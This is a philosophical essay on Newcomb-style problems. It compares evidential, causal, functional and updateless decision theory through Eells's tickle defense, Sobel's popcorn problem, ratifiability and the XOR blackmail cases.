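Sobel's Popcorn Problem is harder on Eells. You are at the cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You also believe that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too fast for you to notice, when and only when there is some left. You are suggestible, so you are nearly sure that you will go to the lobby only if the signal makes you. Sobel ranks the outcomes in words, and the numbers here are added for illustration:

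| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | very good (10) | very bad (−10) |
| Don't go | bad (−2) | so-so (0) |

Suppose you think the probability that there is popcorn is 0.01. Under CDT, going then has a value of −9.8 and not going has a value of −0.02, so you should stay in your seat. But your going would be an almost certain sign that there is popcorn. If the probability of popcorn given that you go is 0.99, going has a value of 9.8 under EDT, and not going has a value of about 0.

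Sobel grants Eells that deliberation removes the correlation, but argues that this doesn't help. At the start, EDT favors going. Once you notice this, you think it more likely that you will go, and so more likely that there is popcorn. You end up nearly sure there is popcorn whether or not you go, though your only sign of it is your own calculations. Act and state are now independent, as Eells wanted, but EDT still assigns going a value of 9.8, against about −2 for not going.

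Eells replied in 1989 that the case is not a counterexample to EDT or to his theory of deliberation. An evidentialist can support this by pointing to the source of your inclination to go. If you know that it came from calculating expected values, you have no reason to attribute it to a signal on the screen, so it shouldn't make you more confident that there is popcorn. Once you see that, EDT implies that you should stay in your seat.

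This seems a good answer to the story about the signal, but Sobel notes that the same probabilities could have a different basis. Suppose the manager predicts who will come out for popcorn and stocks it accordingly. Then an inclination that comes from calculation is as good a sign of popcorn as any other, provided the manager can foresee it. It is less clear in this version that going is a mistake, because someone who has settled on going has real evidence that there is popcorn, and CDT would also recommend going, given that evidence. The two theories still recommend different choices at the start, when the person is nearly sure there is no popcorn.

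Sobel (1988) goes further in *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories*. He argues that even ideal followers of EDT and CDT would act differently in some problems without a dominant act. He adds that they would hope for different things in some cases where someone else is choosing or there is nothing to choose. This counts against Eells if a theory of rational choice should fit smoothly with a theory of what it is rational to want to be true.

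### Whether CDT needs metatickles too

In 1985 Eells argued that CDT too gives wrong answers unless its followers attend to metatickles, and that the intricacy of his defense was therefore no reason to prefer CDT. His argument relies on *ratifiability*, the idea behind the rule that Jeffrey proposed and then gave up. An act is ratifiable if, assuming you have decided on it, it still looks at least as good as the alternatives.

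Skyrms makes this precise in causal terms. Let U(B | A) be the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the probabilities that the states would have if you learned that you were doing A. Then A is ratifiable when, for every alternative B:

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A)

In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing passes, because if you assume you will take one box, taking both would still get you $1,000 more. In Death in Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing passes.

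Jeffrey's own version uses evidential values instead. In the popcorn case, both going and not going are ratifiable on Skyrms's definition, but Sobel argues that only going is ratifiable on Jeffrey's. If you had decided not to go and then found yourself going anyway, you would suspect that the signal was at work, so going would look better even assuming you had decided against it.

Armendt discusses a simple version of Eells's charge against CDT, which Eells and William Harper presented in 1987. You have three options, and a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether you will choose C:

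| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast not-C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Let *p* be your probability that the predictor forecast C. Under CDT, A is worth 1 + 4*p*, B is worth 3 − *p* and C is worth 2 + 2*p*. So B is best if *p* is below 1/3, C if *p* is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if *p* is above 1/2. But only B is ratifiable. If you decide on A, the predictor almost certainly forecast not-C, so B would be better. If you decide on C, the predictor almost certainly forecast C, so A would be better.

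Eells and Harper concluded that B is the right choice and that CDT goes wrong whenever *p* is above 1/3. To fix this, Harper wanted to add a rule to CDT that excludes unratifiable acts, while Eells wanted people who follow CDT to learn from their own deliberation. EDT also needs metatickles here, since without them it recommends C, which almost certainly yields 4.

Armendt denies that CDT has made a mistake. If you come to the problem with *p* above 1/2, you should choose A. If you learn something by watching yourself deliberate, you should then apply CDT to your new probabilities. A ratifiable act, meaning one you would be happy with afterward, is desirable when available, but Armendt holds that the correct act is the one with the highest causal expected utility.

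He also sees no reason to think that deliberation would always lead to B, and the example supports him. Suppose *p* starts at 0.6 and you adjust gradually. You lean toward A, which makes a forecast of C less likely, so *p* falls. Once *p* is just below 1/2, C becomes the best act, and leaning toward it pushes *p* back up. You can get stuck at 1/2, where A and C are both worth 3 and B is worth only 2.5. So attending to metatickles doesn't reliably produce the answer Eells thought correct.

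Even if B is correct, CDT needs metatickles only in problems like this one, where no act dominates. EDT also needs them in Newcomb's problem and the smoking case.

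## Why functional and updateless decision theory still take one box

Eells's argument is little help to someone who would smoke in the smoking case but wants to take one box, because the self-knowledge that leads EDT to recommend smoking also leads it to recommend taking both boxes. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) raises this problem with a variant of the smoking case, in which a gene causes both throat abscesses and a tendency to chew gum, while chewing gum protects against abscesses. Ideally, he writes, a tickle defense would let an evidentialist chew the gum and still take one box. An evidentialist could use the defense in the gum case and drop it in Newcomb's problem, but nobody had formalized this, and "one would like to know why" the cases differ.

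Yudkowsky also distrusts metatickles, because an agent who keeps revising a tentative decision has "no guarantee that the algorithm terminates". In Newcomb's problem, though, both Skyrms's model and Huttegger's settle down. A one-boxer would object to Huttegger's model because it settles on two boxes. Yudkowsky notes that when Eells wrote, most decision theorists thought two-boxing was rational, so they counted it in the defense's favor that it led to two-boxing.

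### Taking one box as an evidentialist

An evidentialist can block Eells's argument by supposing that the predictor is infallible. The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1984 that if the probability of a correct prediction is 1, that probability stays at 1 whatever else you learn. So no tickle can screen off your choice from what is in the box. Huttegger's result requires some doubt about the predictor for the same reason.

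In the example of the 1,000 choosers, Eells's argument relied on the 100 people who acted against their leanings, the same people the predictor got wrong. With an infallible predictor, there are no such people. If your leaning still leaves both acts open, the predictor must have used information beyond your leaning, and your choice is perfect evidence of what is in the box.

This works only if you are certain that the predictor never errs. Suppose instead that the predictor bases its prediction on your leaning, and that one person in a million acts against theirs. EDT then recommends both boxes to someone who is sure of their leaning. Eliminating that one-in-a-million error would raise a one-boxer's average winnings by one dollar, from $999,999 to $1,000,000, but would reverse EDT's recommendation. The Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that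 it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference, and he attributes this belief to a well-documented cognitive illusion. If he is right, an evidentialist who takes one box needs a reason that also applies to fallible predictors.

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed offers such a reason. He accepts the tickle defense in medical cases because it is plausible there that the gene affects your choice only through your beliefs and desires, and that you know these well enough. Addictive drugs, for example, are thought to work by changing what people want. But in Newcomb's problem you know only that the predictor is usually right, so the record of past choosers is your best guide unless you have more specific information that makes it irrelevant. If you could see the million in the opaque box, you would have such information, and Ahmed agrees that you should then take both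 boxes. In the standard problem you don't have it, so you should take one.

Ahmed treats some prisoner's dilemmas in the same way. Two prisoners may share beliefs and desires, but they may also reason or carry out decisions in similar ways. Knowing your own beliefs and desires doesn't remove the correlation that comes from these other similarities. With stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT recommends cooperating if you think the other player is more than 50.05 percent likely to choose as you do.

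Eells could reply that a person who knows their own leaning does have more specific information, just as a smoker who feels the urge does. Whether this reply works depends on what you believe about the predictor. If you think the predictor relied on your leaning, Ahmed's own standard seems to favor taking both boxes. If you think it may have used something you can't detect, as Huttegger allows, Eells's second premise fails and EDT recommends taking one box.

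Schwarz doubts that the defense works even in the medical cases. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, he argues that decision theory requires people to choose the best act given their actual beliefs and desires, which they can do without knowing what those are. Ahmed suggests that smokers who don't know about their desire would discover it by deliberating. Schwarz answers that EDT can no longer evaluate abstaining if they have become certain they will smoke, and that smoking would still be bad news if they are only fairly confident.

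He then describes a smoking case meant to defeat the defense. The gene causes such a strong desire to smoke that everyone who has it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene but don't know that, and you would slightly enjoy smoking. Abstaining would show that you lack the gene, so EDT recommends it, while CDT recommends smoking. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent. Eells might say that someone with only a slight desire to smoke should be able to tell that it isn't overwhelming, and so would know before choosing that they lack the gene.

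### Functional decision theory

Schwarz also describes a version of Newcomb's problem that needs no superhuman predictor. You have taken a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes. You see a transparent box with $10 in it and an opaque box that may hold $1,000. An experimenter tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that today's opaque box holds the $1,000 only if you took the opaque box alone yesterday.

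Suppose you know exactly what you believe and want, and that neither has changed since yesterday. You still have to work out which choice those beliefs and desires support to know what you chose yesterday, and you probably reached the same conclusion then as you will now.

Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from this kind of connection. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too. A predictor with an accurate model of you is like the second calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function both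 "subjunctively depend" on it. They don't think this requires a common cause, since humans and aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would build calculators that agreed.

The three theories differ in what they vary when they compare acts. If V is the value of the outcome and E its expected value, they choose the act *a* that maximizes:

EDT: E(V | act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(output = a))

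The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting one variable directly and recalculating only what depends on it. Setting the act leaves the prediction as it was, while setting the output of the procedure changes both the act and the prediction. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, the expected value under FDT is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

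Yudkowsky and Soares consider an objection much like Eells's argument. An agent who follows FDT knows that such agents take one box, so she is nearly certain of her choice and 99 percent sure that the million is there. It may then seem that she should take both. They answer that to consider taking both, she has to imagine her procedure giving a different output. The predictor's model would then have given that output too, and the box would probably be empty.

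In terms of the earlier argument, Eells compares people who have the same R but act differently, which they can do only by slipping. Someone using FDT keeps R as the input and asks what would follow if the procedure turned it into a different choice. A predictor who works out the choice from R would then have predicted that different choice too. So the connection between your choice and the prediction remains, however well you know your beliefs and desires.

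A gene doesn't compute what you will choose, so changing the output of your decision procedure doesn't change your chance of cancer, and FDT recommends smoking. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to people with a cancer-causing lesion and −$1 to people without it, and the agent doesn't know whether she has it. If the lesion has probability *p*, an agent who has it calculates that smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. She doesn't need a tickle, so FDT avoids Lewis's objection about people who know themselves imperfectly.

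Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational person can't both smoke and take one box, because the two problems have the same structure. Under FDT the structures differ, because only Newcomb's problem contains a model of the agent. FDT's advice therefore depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor of the 1,000 choosers measured only a temperament that people had before they began to reason, that temperament would be like the gene in the smoking problem, and FDT would recommend taking both boxes, as Eells does.

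Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the tickle defense produces a version of EDT that smokes and takes both boxes, and they don't claim to have found a mistake in Eells's reasoning. They agree with him that it is contrived to have people choose without knowing their own desires. They also consider the smoking case unfair to EDT because nobody would smoke in a population of people who followed EDT, so smoking and the lesion wouldn't be correlated. They recommend that philosophers abandon the case.

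They are less accurate in describing the metatickle defense as a way to push the agent's probability of one-boxing to 0, because Eells needed that probability only to be close to 0 or 1.

FDT lacks the economy that attracted Eells to EDT. Like CDT, it requires a specification of which things depend causally on which, but it also requires a specification of which things depend on the output of a mathematical function. The agent must consider what would be true if a function gave an output it does not actually give, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for answering such questions. They say that working out these dependencies from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

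### A blackmail case

Yudkowsky and Soares use a case they call XOR blackmail to show that self-knowledge can't rescue EDT in general. You have heard a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether you would pay $1,000 if a letter asked you to. The predictor sends the letter if you have termites and wouldn't pay, or if you don't have termites and would pay, but not otherwise. The letter explains this rule.

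| | Predictor expects you to pay | Predictor expects you to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Letter | No letter |
| Termites | No letter | Letter |

Suppose the letter arrives and the predictor never errs. You can then be certain that you have no termites if you pay and that you have them if you refuse. EDT therefore recommends paying, even to someone with perfect self-knowledge. But people who would pay have termites just as often as people who would refuse, and they lose $1,000 whenever they have no termites. CDT and FDT recommend refusing.

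This is a serious problem for EDT, but it relies on the same certainty as Seidenfeld's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor for simplicity and say that a fallible one could easily take its place. That change could matter for Eells's defense. Suppose the predictor goes by your beliefs and desires and can't foresee slips. If you know from R that the predictor expected you to pay, the letter already shows that you have no termites. If you know that it expected you to refuse, the letter shows that you have them. In both cases, paying is no further evidence about termites, so EDT recommends keeping the $1,000.

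### Choosing a policy before the tickle

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates policies using the probabilities you had before you observed anything. A policy specifies an act for each thing you might observe. A tickle is something you observe, and so is a metatickle if you discover your beliefs and desires by watching yourself deliberate. UDT lets you respond to either, but only as the best policy specifies.

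Suppose the predictor foresees your policy as reliably as in the original example. Before you learn which way you lean, "take one box whatever I notice" is worth $900,000, and "take both boxes whatever I notice" is worth $101,000. When you later notice that you lean toward one box, an ordinary evidentialist recalculates and takes both. An agent following UDT doesn't recalculate, because people whose policy is to take both at this point usually find the opaque box empty.

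The same reasoning applies to a tickle as informative as Huttegger's finger, or to a case where both boxes are transparent. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the predictor puts in the million only if they expect you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see the million. Suppose they are right 99 percent of the time, and you would take both boxes if you saw no million. The policy of leaving the $1,000 is then worth $990,010 on average, and the policy of taking it is worth $11,000. FDT and UDT recommend leaving the $1,000 even when you can see the million, whereas CDT and ordinary EDT recommend taking both boxes.

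FDT and UDT agree here because they are closely related. Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred version of FDT also compares policies. The original UDT relied on what Abram Demski, in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, calls a "mathematical intuition module", meant to work out what would happen if the agent's procedure gave a different output. Demski's post considers whether probabilities conditional on the policy could replace this module. The result would be an updateless form of EDT that keeps some of the economy Eells wanted.

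Updateless EDT handles the termite case well. Before the letter arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence about your house, so you should refuse. It may do worse in the smoking case. If the gene affects only your urges and not which policy you adopt, adopting a policy of smoking is no evidence about the gene, and updateless EDT recommends smoking.

But suppose the gene also influences which policy people settle on, so that the policy itself is correlated with cancer. With Schwarz's figures from the first section, the policy of smoking is then worth −7 and the policy of abstaining −2. An ordinary evidentialist who noticed the urge could reconsider and smoke, but an updateless one can't use the urge because they compare policies before noticing it. So the tickle defense can fail for updateless EDT because it doesn't recalculate, which is also what lets it take one box.

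Demski offers a more careful variant of the smoking case that CDT solves and updateless EDT doesn't. The agent in it acts on its desires without having beliefs about what they are, which he concedes is a bad way to design an agent. A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* doubts that the case is decisive, because the same kind of agent could be used in a counterexample to CDT. The original UDT handles the smoking case more easily, because it can treat the gene as independent of your procedure's output, but this requires the extra notion of dependence that updateless EDT was supposed to avoid.

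### Rewarding the disposition or the act

Two-boxers can accept all of these figures and still deny that the figures are a reason to take one box. On their view, the predictor rewards people for having been disposed to take one box when the prediction was made. Having that disposition may be worth a great deal, but by the time you choose, the prediction is over and leaving $1,000 behind gains you nothing.

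Yudkowsky points out that even followers of CDT would bind themselves in advance to take one box, since doing so before the prediction would cause the predictor to put in the million. They would have no reason to bind themselves to give up gum or cigarettes. He takes this as evidence that Newcomb's problem differs in structure from the gum and smoking problems. The argument does show a difference, but it concerns a choice made before the prediction. A two-boxer can agree about that choice and still recommend taking both boxes after the prediction.

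Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory that advises people to stop following it is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. They also reject the charge that Newcomb's problem simply rewards irrationality. Newcomb's predictor bases the reward only on which act people will choose, so anyone can win the million by predictably taking one box, however they decide. A predictor who rewarded people for always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet would, by contrast, be rewarding a way of deciding, and nobody would think this made alphabetical choice rational.

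The distinction between rewarding a way of deciding and rewarding an act seems sound, but it doesn't fully answer the two-boxer, because the predictor fills the box in response to a prediction, not the act. The prediction and the act differ when the predictor has made a mistake. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer can run a program that will publish a damaging secret unless you pay $1,000. Publication would cost you $1,000,000 and would also hurt the blackmailer, who therefore runs the program only after predicting that you will pay.

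Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of the people who would refuse. People who would refuse then lose $900 on average, and people who would pay lose $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. It recommends this even when the recipient of the blackmail letter knows that the blackmailer made a mistake, although refusing will then lose $1,000,000 and paying only $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because people who would refuse are so rarely blackmailed. A two-boxer would tell the recipient to pay, since refusing can no longer prevent the blackmail.
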